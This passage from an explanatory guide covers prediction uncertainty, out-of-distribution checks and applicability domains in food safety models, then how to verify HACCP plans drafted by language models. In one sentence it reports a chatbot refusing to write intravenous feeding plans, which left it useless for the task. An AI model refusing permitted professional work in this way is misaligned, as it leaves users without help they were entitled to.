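| 100% | 0.431 | 44.5% |
| 90% | 0.486 | 49.5% |
| 80% | 0.542 | 55.8% |

When the model decided 80% of cases, its error rate was 19.5% lower than when it decided all of them, compared with a 10.9% reduction for the best competing model. The uncertainty score therefore identifies some likely mistakes.

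The last column is easy to misread because it leaves out high-risk inspections that the model referred. The published figures imply that the 2025 data contained about 700 high-risk inspections and that the model found roughly 315 of them when it decided every case. At 80%, it again found about 315, but out of roughly 565. The percentage rose because about 140 high-risk inspections that the model would have missed were referred instead.

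Referral improves safety only if someone finds those 140 among about 1,700 referred cases. Cai and Tsai suggest leaving such cases to routine scheduling, having an inspector review them or gathering more information. Their study used past records, so it could not measure how many high-risk businesses those steps would catch in time.

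## Checking whether a case resembles the data the model was built on

Like the New York inspection model, many models can predict a low risk without showing how little relevant data supports the prediction. A growth model will produce a number for any temperature and pH entered, even if no laboratory has tested that combination. A plant therefore needs a separate check that the input resembles the data the model was built on.

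An *out-of-distribution case* is an input unlike those the developers used to build the model. The *applicability domain* is the range of inputs for which tests have shown that the model's predictions are reliable.

### Three kinds of shift

Conditions can move away from a model's data in different ways, and a check on the inputs reveals only some of them.

| What changes | Food example | Can a check on inputs reveal it? |
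|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A new recipe, camera or spectrometer | Usually |
| The prevalence of the hazard | An outbreak season | Rarely |
| The relation between input and hazard | A new strain or adulterant | Not if the inputs look normal |

Suppose the salmon plant cuts the salt in its fish from 3.5% to 2%. *Listeria* responds to salt as it did before, but the model was built without data on lots with 2% salt. The plant can detect this change in inputs by comparing the new lots with the old ones.

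An outbreak at a fish supplier may raise the contamination rate from 1% to 5% without changing the sensor readings that a contaminated lot produces. The log-odds correction for a new rate handles this, but the plant has to notice the change first. It will show up in laboratory results long before it shows up in the sensor readings.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is the hardest to notice. If a strain that grows twice as fast at 4°C gets into the plant, a lot kept at 4°C with normal pH and salt will still look ordinary and pass every check in this section. Fraud can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues cite a near-infrared model that separated milk containing melamine from pure milk with 100% accuracy. If fraudsters switched to another compound, the spectrum might change only at wavelengths the model does not use. Checking inputs would not have exposed the main flaw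 in Epic's sepsis model either, because the flaw was in how sepsis was defined.

### Moving a model to a new instrument

A new spectrometer can change both the inputs and their meaning. Suppose the old instrument gives a cheese an absorbance of 0.50 at some wavelength and the new one gives it 0.53. A model built on the old readings will treat the cheese as a different one, perhaps with more fat. Chen and colleagues note that performance can degrade when the instrument or its surroundings change, and that the laboratory then has to update the model or carry out *calibration transfer*. (Chemists use "calibration" for the formula that turns a spectrum into a composition, which has nothing to do with stated probabilities.)

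In the simplest kind of transfer, the laboratory scans the same 30 cheeses on both instruments and fits a formula that converts new readings into old ones. If new readings equal 1.04 times the old ones plus 0.01, the conversion is

old reading = (new reading − 0.01) / 1.04

which turns 0.53 back into 0.50. In practice, each wavelength may need its own correction. The laboratory should then check the result on cheeses it didn't use for the fit. The correction also has an applicability domain of its own, since 30 hard cheeses are poor evidence that it works for soft ones.

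### Confident errors outside the data

One might expect a model's probability to drift towards 50% as the input becomes less familiar. Often it does the opposite. Suppose a developer fits a simple model to salmon with 2 to 4% salt and gets

log-odds of contamination = 1 − 1.5 × salt (%)

At 3% salt, the estimated probability of contamination is 2.9%. If the plant launches a product with 6% salt, the estimate drops to 0.03%, but only because the formula extends a straight line to a salt level that nobody has tested in any lot. If the plant injects the stronger brine through needles that carry bacteria from one fish to the next, the real risk could be higher than before.

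Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, fail differently outside their training data, where they give roughly the same answer as at the nearest edge of the data. If the training data stop at 20°C, the forest will predict about the same growth at 30°C as at 20°C. *Listeria* grows faster at 30°C, so the forest will underestimate its growth, which is a fail-dangerous error.

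Neural networks can also give confident labels to things that fit none of their categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Similarly, a camera system trained on clean and mouldy tomatoes might label a piece of glass "clean" because the glass has no mould on it.

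### Ranges and the convex hull

The simplest check is to record the lowest and highest value of each variable in the training data and flag any case with a value outside those limits. This takes almost no effort and catches typing errors, wrong units and some new products, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Suppose a developer built a growth model from experiments at five combinations of temperature and pH: (4°C, pH 6), (4°C, pH 7), (20°C, pH 7), (20°C, pH 5) and (12°C, pH 5). A food manufacturer wants a prediction for a food at 5°C and pH 5.1. The food passes both range checks because its temperature is between 4°C and 20°C and its pH is between 5 and 7, but none of the experiments covered food that was both cold and acidic.

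The *convex hull* takes combinations into account. It is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. One edge of this hull runs from (4°C, pH 6) to (12°C, pH 5), so between those temperatures the lowest pH inside the hull is

pH = 6 − (temperature − 4) / 8

At 5°C that gives a pH of 5.875. The food's pH of 5.1 is well below this, so the food lies outside the hull and the model would be extrapolating.

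The same test works with any number of variables. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For example, (8°C, pH 6) is inside because it lies halfway between the training points (4°C, pH 7) and (12°C, pH 5).

In this example the hull fills 87.5% of the rectangle formed by the two ranges, but with more variables it usually fills far less. According to ComBase (2025), a public database and set of growth models for bacteria in food, the hull typically fills less than half of the "brick" formed by the ranges. For such a model, a combination picked at random from within the ranges is more likely than not to be an extrapolation.

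Food microbiologists have known about this problem for decades. In *Effects of parameterization on the performance of empirical models*, Baranyi, Ross and colleagues (1996) argued that people should use a model fitted to measurements only within the region of conditions those measurements cover, called the interpolation region. They warned that this region is sometimes unexpectedly small. They also compared models with different numbers of parameters and showed that predictions can be unreliable close to the region's boundary.

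ComBase itself later ran into this problem with its old model for *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The model covered 5 to 34°C, pH 4.9 to 7.4, up to 9.5% salt and up to 60% carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide in a package slows bacterial growth, but at 20°C, pH 5 and 8% salt the model predicted that adding it would speed up growth. Each value was within its range, but ComBase had no data for food that was both that acidic and that salty.

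The cause is visible in the formula. In the old model, each percentage point of carbon dioxide changed the natural logarithm of the growth rate by

−0.0018 × pH + 0.060 × √(1 − water activity)

Water activity measures how much water is available to bacteria, and salt lowers it. At pH 5 and 0.5% salt, the sum is −0.0059, so the model correctly predicts that carbon dioxide slows growth. At 8% salt, the sum is +0.0044, so the model predicts that carbon dioxide speeds growth. A producer comparing two packages could have concluded that the one without carbon dioxide was safer.

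Developers had left terms in the model that the data didn't support, and the team discovered the mistake only because users reported strange results. The December 2025 update removed the salt term for this bacterium, so in the new version carbon dioxide always slows its predicted growth.

A model can also be unreliable for cases inside the hull, because the hull can contain large gaps where the model has never been tested. One remedy is to run new experiments in the gaps. *Evaluation of Models Describing the Growth of Nalidixic Acid-Resistant E. coli O157:H7* did this for models of bacterial growth on spinach and lettuce, using temperatures between those of the original experiments. For spinach, the bias factors for delay, growth rate and maximum density were between 0.89 and 1.01, where 1 means no average bias.

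The hull is also of little use for raw spectra or images. To enclose any volume, it needs at least one more training point than there are variables. With 700 wavelengths and 55 samples, practically every new spectrum would fall outside the hull. An analyst has to condense the spectrum into a few numbers first or use a different check.

### Errors near the edge of the data

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Listeria monocytogenes Growth*, Terlizzi, Speranza and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model lost near the edges of its data. They trained a random forest to predict how many days *Listeria* takes to multiply a hundredfold, given the temperature, pH, salt, nitrite and initial number of bacteria.

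A case counted as "interior" if all five variables fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the data, and "boundary" if at least one did not. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.26 days for the 194 interior cases and 6.03 days for the 224 boundary cases. The average error was close to zero in both groups, so predictions near the edge were more scattered but not consistently too long or too short. This scatter can still be dangerous because some predicted times will be several days too long.

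Every boundary case was still within the data's range, so the study measured the effect of sparse data rather than true extrapolation. More than half of all cases counted as boundary cases, which is typical of models with several inputs. If five independent variables each have 20% of their values in the tails, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases are in the middle on all five.

Long growth times may also explain part of the gap, because *Listeria* grows slowest in the cold, salty food near the edge of the data. In the quarter of cases with the longest times, from 5.5 to 63 days, the typical error was 7.45 days. An error of three days is trivial if the true time is 60 days but serious if it is four. Percentage errors would help separate the effect of long times from the effect of being near the edge.

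The more basic limitation is that the training data contain no measurements of bacteria made for this study. All 428 combinations came from two older prediction programs, and the researchers tested the forest on some of those simulations that they had held back. The test errors therefore measure how closely the forest reproduces the programs' predictions. If one of the programs was extrapolating at some combination of salt and pH, the forest could reproduce the resulting error and still do well on the test. Terlizzi and colleagues say the results don't support using the model for regulatory compliance or process validation, and that experiments in real foods are needed first.

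### Distance and disagreement

A distance check measures how far a new case lies from the training data, so it can give a graded warning instead of a yes or no. The simplest version uses the distance to the most similar training case. The variables need a common scale first, or a difference of 1°C would count the same as a difference of one pH unit.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a case is from the average while allowing for variables that normally move together. For two variables it is

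d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations from each average and r is the correlation. Fish that spends longer in the smoker usually loses more weight. Suppose the correlation is 0.9. A lot that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, which is unremarkable. A lot with the same long smoking time but a weight loss two standard deviations *below* average has a distance of 8.9. Neither value is extreme by itself, but together they suggest a faulty scale, a wrong time or a different product.

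The plant can set the alarm at the distance that 99% of ordinary lots fall below, using lots that were not used to build the model. It should then expect about 10 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary lots. If it makes two very different products, it should measure the distance to each product's average separately. Otherwise, a lot halfway between the two products would look normal, even if the plant had never made anything like it.

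Another approach is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and see whether they agree. Each model might be trained on a different random sample of the data, for example. Suppose all ten models in an ensemble give one lot a 50% probability of contamination. For another lot, five models give 5% and the other five give 95%. The average is 50% for both lots, but only the disagreement about the second lot suggests that the models have learned conflicting rules, perhaps because they had few similar lots to learn from.

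Entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for a 50% probability, separates the two cases:

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

The total is 1 bit for both lots. Disagreement contributes nothing for the first and 0.71 bits for the second.

Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If all ten were trained on winter lots, they may agree about a summer lot and all be wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues add that collecting more familiar cases can make the problem worse, because the models become more alike and may disagree less about unfamiliar cases too. They demonstrated this with a related statistical method, which became worse at spotting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

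### Detectors for neural networks

For images and other complex inputs, researchers have developed out-of-distribution detectors, which give each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. The main types are:

- **Score-based detectors**, which use the classifier's own output. The most common version flags an input if the highest class probability is low.
- **Feature-based detectors**, which measure distance, often the Mahalanobis distance, between the network's internal description of the input and its descriptions of training inputs.
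- **Generative detectors**, which use a separate model trained on the inputs alone, without labels, to estimate how typical a new input is.

All of these methods have serious weaknesses. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based detector could flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector's AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

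In a larger test with 14 networks, score-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Adding an "anything else" category helps only if the developer can anticipate what will turn up. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. A food plant could reasonably add a category for known foreign bodies such as glass and metal, but that category may not catch a type of plastic that was missing from the training data.

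### The applicability domain in toxicology

Toxicologists who predict a chemical's effects from its structure face the same problem, because a model built on one family of compounds may fail on another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set five principles for validating such models, one of which is that each model should have a defined domain of applicability. This domain is similar to the interpolation region in food microbiology, but its variables describe molecules instead of food.

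Published studies often omit this check. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (Iwan, Grisoni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 modelling studies on whether compounds block channels that control the heartbeat. Blocking these channels can cause a potentially fatal heart rhythm disorder, over which at least four drugs left the market between 1997 and 2001. Only 29 of the studies (18.7%) assessed an applicability domain in any form, and only 6 (3.9%) explicitly quantified uncertainty.

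Most of the 29 used variable ranges, distance to the training data, or leverage, which is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Some of the six that quantified uncertainty used ensembles. The survey counts only what researchers reported, so a company may have done further unpublished checks. Still, users of most of the surveyed models, which predict a deadly side effect, would have no published way to tell whether a new compound was too unusual for the model.

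A domain check also doesn't show whether the model addresses the right question. The heart drug verapamil strongly blocks hERG, the channel that most of these models cover, but it doesn't cause the rhythm disorder. A company could therefore be wrong to abandon a drug even when the compound is well inside the model's domain and the model correctly predicts the block.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

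The main objection to out-of-distribution detectors is that an unusual input and a wrong prediction are different things. Either can occur without the other:

| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary clean lot passes | A contaminated lot looks like hundreds of clean ones and passes |
| Unusual input | A new camera takes brighter pictures, but the model still finds the defects | The model labels a piece of glass "clean" |

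A perfect detector of unusual inputs would flag the whole bottom row but miss the contaminated lot in the top row. A model can also give an uncertain prediction for a familiar input. Li, Lu and colleagues found that networks' predictions were less certain for images that resembled the training data but showed several objects, because more than one label could be right. Score-based detectors could hardly tell these images from unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of about 0.6.

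Making a model better at detecting unusual inputs can even make it worse at detecting its own errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network in two ways. One version was better at recognising that handwritten digits were unlike the photographs it was trained on, but its confidence scores were worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites recent studies in which methods optimised for detecting unusual inputs generally did poorly at detecting wrong predictions.

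Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that a system needs two scores, one for how familiar the input looks and one for how confident the model is, and should accept a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold. In their tests, using both scores made classifiers considerably more reliable than using one. The extra score helped most with very unusual inputs and hardly at all with inputs close to the training data. So a plant is more likely to catch a picture of the wrong product than a picture of a slightly different variety of the right one.

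Some of the advantage comes from the main measure, which uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the test data. Two thresholds chosen this way can never do worse than one, because setting one of them low enough switches it off.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) offers more direct evidence for using two scores. Bomatter and Gouk took EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, from two hospital datasets with more than 1,000 participants each. They altered the recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as swapping channels, changing the filters or using the wrong sampling rate. Detectors based on the classifier mostly missed these changes, but generative detectors did much better, especially when the changes were severe.

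But when Bomatter and Gouk looked at which clinical predictions were wrong, both kinds of detector were useful. Some errors came from unusual recordings, which the generative detectors detected, and others from ordinary but difficult ones, for which the classifier's own uncertainty was a reasonable guide. Combining the two caught wrong predictions better than either did alone.

This seems to conflict with Li, Lu and colleagues, who found that generative models can fail badly and that a better model of familiar images sometimes made a worse detector. The difference may come from the test cases, since Bomatter and Gouk simulated recording and processing faults in EEG data, while Li, Lu and colleagues mostly tested images of new kinds of objects. A food company's spectrometer faults are probably closer to the EEG faults, and a new foreign body is closer to the new objects. Neither study used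 food, so a plant should test a detector on its own likely problems. It could scan the wrong species of fish, dim the lights or disconnect a sensor, then compare the scores with those from the same line in normal operation.

Li, Lu and colleagues also question whether flagging is the right goal. If a plant's new camera takes brighter pictures, the plant would usually prefer a model that still works on them to one that rejects them all. Training a network to give low confidence on unfamiliar images can make it less accurate on such pictures. In their experiments, it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that the network should still have recognised. It makes more sense to train on varied pictures so that the model can handle harmless changes, and to flag only changes that could hide a hazard.

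### What to do with a flagged case

A plant should treat a flagged output as if it were missing. The salmon plant's statement of use already requires a hold and a test whenever the estimate is missing, so it covers flagged outputs too. An estimated contamination probability of 0.03% does not justify skipping the test if the product was absent from the data the model was built on.

When a case is flagged, staff should first look for a simple mistake, such as a temperature entered in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the wrong product code or a dirty lens. If they find one, they can correct it and run the model again. They shouldn't keep adjusting the inputs until the flag disappears.

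If the case is unusual, the plant needs evidence from outside the model, normally a laboratory test. By the earlier referral calculation, testing is cheaper than releasing if more than 1.8% of flagged lots are contaminated. The plant can estimate that rate from its past flagged lots. Until it has enough of them for an estimate, testing every flagged lot is the cautious choice. Asking an experienced employee helps only if that person has relevant information that the model lacks, such as how a similar recipe behaved.

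For growth models, a worst-case prediction can sometimes give a quicker answer. The food at 5°C and pH 5.1 lies outside the hull, but a food at 5°C and pH 6.5 lies well inside it. *Listeria* grows faster at pH 6.5, so the plant can use that prediction as a worst case. If growth stays within the limit at pH 6.5, it should also do so at pH 5.1. This works only when scientists know whether each difference speeds up or slows growth, and when everything else about the food lies within the model's domain. The prediction can support a decision about a trial batch, but ComBase's user manual warns that predictions are no substitute for exhaustive testing of a final recipe before release.

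The plant should also record the cause of every flag. If it expects to flag 1% of ordinary lots and flags 30% in the week after a recipe change, it has a new product rather than a run of odd lots. Testing each flagged lot will keep customers safe for a while, but the plant should also use the results to find out whether the model works for the new recipe. Until it knows, it shouldn't raise the alarm threshold just to stop the flags.

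## Checking plans and answers written by language models

A growth model gives one number for each food, which a laboratory can check by measurement. After a few hundred comparisons, the plant knows the model's typical error. A language model's draft of a HACCP plan may contain 60 separate claims, and no single test covers them all. Draft Annex 22 would bar language models from critical uses in drug factories, but food companies are free to use them and need a way to check the text.

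Some claims in a plan matter much more than others. A wrong cooking temperature, for example, is far more likely to make people ill than a wrong job title. The draft may also leave out a hazard, leaving the reviewer no sentence to mark as wrong. A chatbot may write a different plan each time, so checking one draft gives only weak evidence about the next.

Most plans will contain a mistake even when nearly every claim is right. If a plan makes 60 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about 30% of such plans (0.98⁶⁰) are free of errors. If ten of the claims are critical, about 18% of plans have an error in at least one of them.

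### What an average grade hides

The University of Idaho published Verburg-Hamlett's *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* in February 2026. She graded each section of three documents that ChatGPT had written, giving 1 point for correct material, 0.5 for potentially misleading material and 0 for incorrect material. She also gave several scores of 0.75, which her rubric doesn't define.

| Document | Points | Score | One of the faults |
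|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier questionnaire | 5.75 of 7 | 82.1% | Doesn't ask which major allergens the ingredient contains |
| Pest-control programme | 7.75 of 9 | 86.1% | Puts bait stations indoors |
| Internal audit policy | 10.75 of 11 | 97.7% | Suggests that only key areas need a yearly audit |

(The bulletin prints the last maximum as 10, but it has 11 scored sections, and only 11 gives 97.7%.)

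The pest-control programme placed bait stations along the factory's inside walls. These usually hold rodent poison, which could end up in food. Verburg-Hamlett called this part of the draft critically inaccurate, because a plant should use only live traps indoors. She still gave the section 0.5, the same score she gave a section whose fault was naming the pest-control company in the policy, which would force the plant to revise the document whenever it changed contractor. If she had given the bait-station section zero, the programme would still have scored 80.6%.

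The same section also contained a fail-safe error. The section banned all pesticide use during production, although plants often spray doorways and walls while running. The ban could inconvenience a factory that never closes, but it wouldn't put pesticide near the food.

These scores come from one grader and one draft of each document. The model was GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, and the prompts were one or two sentences long and gave no facts about a particular plant. None of the three documents was a hazard analysis. Her earlier bulletin, *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (2024), included one for raw milk, and she recalls that some results in that round were promising while others fell significantly short. The new grading is good evidence that a draft can look sound and contain a serious error, but it can't show how often this happens, especially with newer models.

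In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a chemical plant's piping diagram and work out what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared studies written by four language models with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's study, but only 19 to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. The similarity scores may partly reflect shared format and vocabulary, which language models reproduce easily.

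Thorough answers can mislead in the same way. In *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots' performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition*, ChatGPT produced a complete intravenous feeding plan for each of ten simulated patients, but the plans' median accuracy was 57.7%. Copilot refused to write any plans, which made it useless for the task, but its failure was obvious.

### Checking claim by claim

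A company can check a draft more reliably if it stops treating the document as a unit:

1. Split the text into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Rank the claims by the harm that an error would cause.
3. Trace every critical claim to a primary source, such as the regulation, a published experiment or the plant's own records.
4. Compare the draft's hazards with a list that someone made without seeing the draft.
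5. Repeat the request in other words and investigate the differences.

Suppose a chatbot writes this for the imaginary salmon plant:

> Cold smoking at 28°C for 12 hours kills *Listeria*, so the vacuum-packed fish needs no routine testing and keeps for 30 days at 4°C. Staff record the smoker temperature every hour, as 21 CFR Part 123 requires.

These two sentences contain five claims:

| Claim | Harm if wrong | Where to check | Result |
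|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking at 28°C kills *Listeria* | High | Published experiments | False: *Listeria* can grow at 28°C |
| The fish needs no routine testing | High | Rests on the claim above | Unsupported |
| The fish keeps for 30 days at 4°C | High | A shelf-life study of this product | Unsupported until the plant has one |
| Staff record the temperature hourly | Medium | The plant's records | True |
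| Part 123 requires hourly records | Low | The regulation | False: the plant sets the interval in its plan |

Splitting the text shows that the first two claims are linked, because the testing rule depends on a false statement about smoking. A reviewer who looked only at the rule might think it a matter of judgement.

The last claim contains a common kind of error that is easy to miss. Part 123 is the real seafood regulation, so a reviewer who checks only that the reference exists will accept the claim. The reviewer has to find the passage and check whether it supports the claim. Another chatbot's answer isn't a primary source, and neither is a website that repeats the claim without evidence.

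Claims that relax a control should rank highest, such as that a hazard is unlikely, a test is unnecessary or a shorter cooking time is enough. An error in one of these usually makes the product less safe. The plant should check every critical claim but can sample the rest. If it checks 59 randomly chosen minor claims and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the minor claims are wrong, by the same arithmetic used earlier for clean test records.

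Checking takes up some of the time that companies hope to save by using AI. Many people in Ferguson's survey of food safety staff said AI had cut the time for certain tasks by half or more. If a draft saves eight hours of writing, but tracing its ten critical claims takes half an hour each, the company saves only three hours, and one that counts all eight has probably skipped the checking.

A language model can introduce errors when it revises a plan that staff have already checked. If the plant asks it to shorten the plan, for example, it may also change a temperature. Staff should compare the old and new versions with ordinary text-comparison software and recheck whatever changed.

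### Finding what the draft leaves out

The draft in the salmon example omits a serious hazard. Vacuum packing removes oxygen, which allows *Clostridium botulinum* to grow and produce its toxin if salt and cold don't prevent this. The table covers only claims the draft makes, so a reviewer could correct all five and still approve a dangerous plan.

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's April warning letter to the drug maker that had used AI to write its specifications and procedures, describes an omission of this kind. According to the letter, the company failed to review those documents and sold its products without process validation, which is the evidence that a manufacturing process consistently makes what it should. The company told investigators that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement for validation.

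A reviewer who started with the regulation and looked for a document to satisfy each requirement would have had a much better chance of noticing the missing validation than a careful proofreader, since the documents could have been accurate in every sentence and still lacked it. The FDA told the company that if it resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output. This review protects patients only if that person knows what the output should include.

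The letter is the regulator's account, and it omits the AI tool's name and what the company asked it. The tool might well have explained validation if asked directly. Investigators also found insects in the building and products released without microbiological tests, so the company's problems went far beyond its use of AI.

Short answers can also be accurate but incomplete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that answers from Copilot and Gemini were highly accurate but only moderately complete. In the Idaho supplier questionnaire, the missing allergen question lowered the score by a quarter of a point, the same deduction as for failing to limit the age of the supplier's documents.

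The best protection is a hazard list that the food safety team writes before opening the draft, because people who have just read ten plausible hazards may find it harder to think of an eleventh. The team can draw on regulators' hazard guides, past recalls and complaints the plant has received. Chen and colleagues describe knowledge graphs, databases that link ingredients and processes to known hazards, which could supply part of the list.

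The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the team lists 12 real hazards, the draft lists 10, and 8 appear on both. The draft found 8 of the team's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards that exist, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two lists together contain 14 hazards, so about one is still missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. But both will tend to include the obvious hazards and omit the obscure ones, so the number missing is probably higher.

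Audit questions are not an independent check on a HACCP plan if the same chatbot wrote both. A model that omits botulism from the plan may also omit it from the audit. Some of Ferguson's respondents reported that AI generates their HACCP plans and their audit questions.

Telling the model to act as an auditor is unlikely to solve this. In May 2026, Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to answer a questionnaire in five roles, including auditor, manager and production worker, and compared the results with answers from 90 professionals in Greece (*Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?*, 2026). GPT-4.1's answers differed by role on some questions, such as the burden of paperwork, but its overall ratings were high in all five roles, averaging 4.5 out of 5. It rated both the obstacles to HACCP and the readiness for digital tools higher than the professionals did.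 The study compared opinions about HACCP and did not test whether GPT-4.1 can write an accurate plan.

### Repeating the request in other words

The wording of a request can change which hazards a model finds. An early measurement of this in food safety comes from *Extracting chemical food safety hazards from the scientific literature automatically* (Özen, Mu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave an open-source model summaries of scientific papers, one at a time, and asked it to list the chemical hazards in a particular food. They tried three prompts: a plain request, a list of numbered steps, and a request laid out like computer code. The model always chose the most probable next word, so random variation can't explain the differences in its answers.

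| Prompt | Leafy greens: correct hazards among those returned | Shellfish: correct hazards among those returned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 91 of 102 (89.2%) |
| Numbered steps | 21 of 21 (100%) | 73 of 79 (92.4%) |
| Code-like | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 39 of 42 (92.9%) |

The team chose the numbered steps and tested that prompt on dairy, maize and salmon, where its accuracy averaged 93%.

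That figure is the share of returned hazards that were correct, so a missed hazard doesn't lower it. For shellfish, the plain prompt had the lowest accuracy but found 91 correct hazards, compared with 73 for the numbered steps, which means the numbered steps missed at least 18 hazards that the plain prompt found. Someone preparing a hazard analysis might reasonably prefer the plain prompt, because an expert can delete 11 wrong entries more easily than notice 18 missing ones.

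Some of the errors were subtle. The model listed aflatoxin M1 as a hazard in maize after reading about contaminated milk and maize-based cattle feed. Cows produce aflatoxin M1 after eating contaminated feed, so it occurs in the milk, not the maize. In other cases, the model named specific drugs, such as ampicillin, when the summary mentioned only antimicrobials. Özen and colleagues counted these as correct because the drugs are hazards in that food. But the cited paper's summary doesn't support these claims, so anyone checking them would need another source.

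The model in this study was small and is now old, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Answers were still inconsistent in some later tests. WCBM's *Study finds ChatGPT answers inaccurate and inconsistent, Washington State University says* describes researchers who asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 scientific hypotheses were true, repeating each question ten times. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, while guessing would be right about half the time.

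A plant can use this variability to find more hazards by generating several drafts. Suppose a model mentions a certain hazard in 70% of its drafts. A single draft has a 30% chance of omitting it, but the chance that five independent drafts all omit it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Each draft should come from a new session, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The plant should then check every hazard that appears in any draft, because a majority vote would discard a real hazard that only one draft mentioned.

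Comparing drafts can't reveal a hazard that the model never mentions or a false claim that appears in all five drafts. It also works poorly if every request is vague. The trade magazine Food in Canada contrasts a general question about the risks in hot dogs with one about microbial risks in factory-made hot dogs containing ground chicken, water, spices, phosphate and nitrite. The plant should give the model the same details of ingredients, process and packaging each time and vary only the way it asks.

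### Asking the model how sure it is

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues against relying on a model's stated confidence in its claims, because that statement is just more generated text. On this view, a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. If so, staff have a reason not to limit their checks to the claims a model rates as doubtful, though doing so would save a lot of work.

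The experimental results are more mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Their stated confidence was still informative, because higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

But the models were most overconfident on difficult questions and often underconfident on easy ones. One task was to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age. When the prediction had to fall within a year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. Models marketed as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others.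 If the same pattern holds in food safety, models will be most overconfident about unusual products, where a plant has the least experience of its own.

Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches whether their answers are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated Brier scores, where lower is better. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than guessing would. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 a program would get by stating 50% confidence every time, whatever its answers. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so a recent release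 date doesn't guarantee a good score.

Some of the gap in Brier scores comes from differences in how many questions each model got right. The questions were puzzles about geometry, arithmetic and obscure facts, and good calibration on those may not carry over to fish processing.

Small models seem to give the least reliable confidence figures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (a measure of size) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. A company that runs a small model on its own computers to protect its recipes may therefore get confidence figures that are almost useless.

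A plant can measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy by recording, for every claim staff check, the stated confidence and whether the claim was right. If 150 of 200 claims at "90% sure" turn out to be right, staff should read 90% as 75% for similar claims from that version of the model. Among claims of equal importance, they can then check those with lower confidence first. They shouldn't use confidence to skip a critical claim, and it can't help them find hazards missing from the draft, because those have no confidence figure.

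### Giving the model the source documents

Many companies try to reduce errors with *retrieval-augmented generation* (retrieval). Software searches a chosen set of documents for passages related to the question and gives the model both the passages and the question. The salmon plant's set might contain Part 123, the FDA's seafood guidance and its own procedures. The model can then use rules that were missing from its training data or have changed since it was trained. If the system displays the passages, staff can also trace claims much faster.

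Most of the evidence comes from medicine and is favourable overall but uneven. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises three comparisons. Retrieval eliminated fabricated answers to a set of questions about the contrast agents used in medical scans, and cut them by more than 40% for public-health questions. On questions about preventing heart infections with antibiotics, it barely changed one model's accuracy and made two others less accurate.

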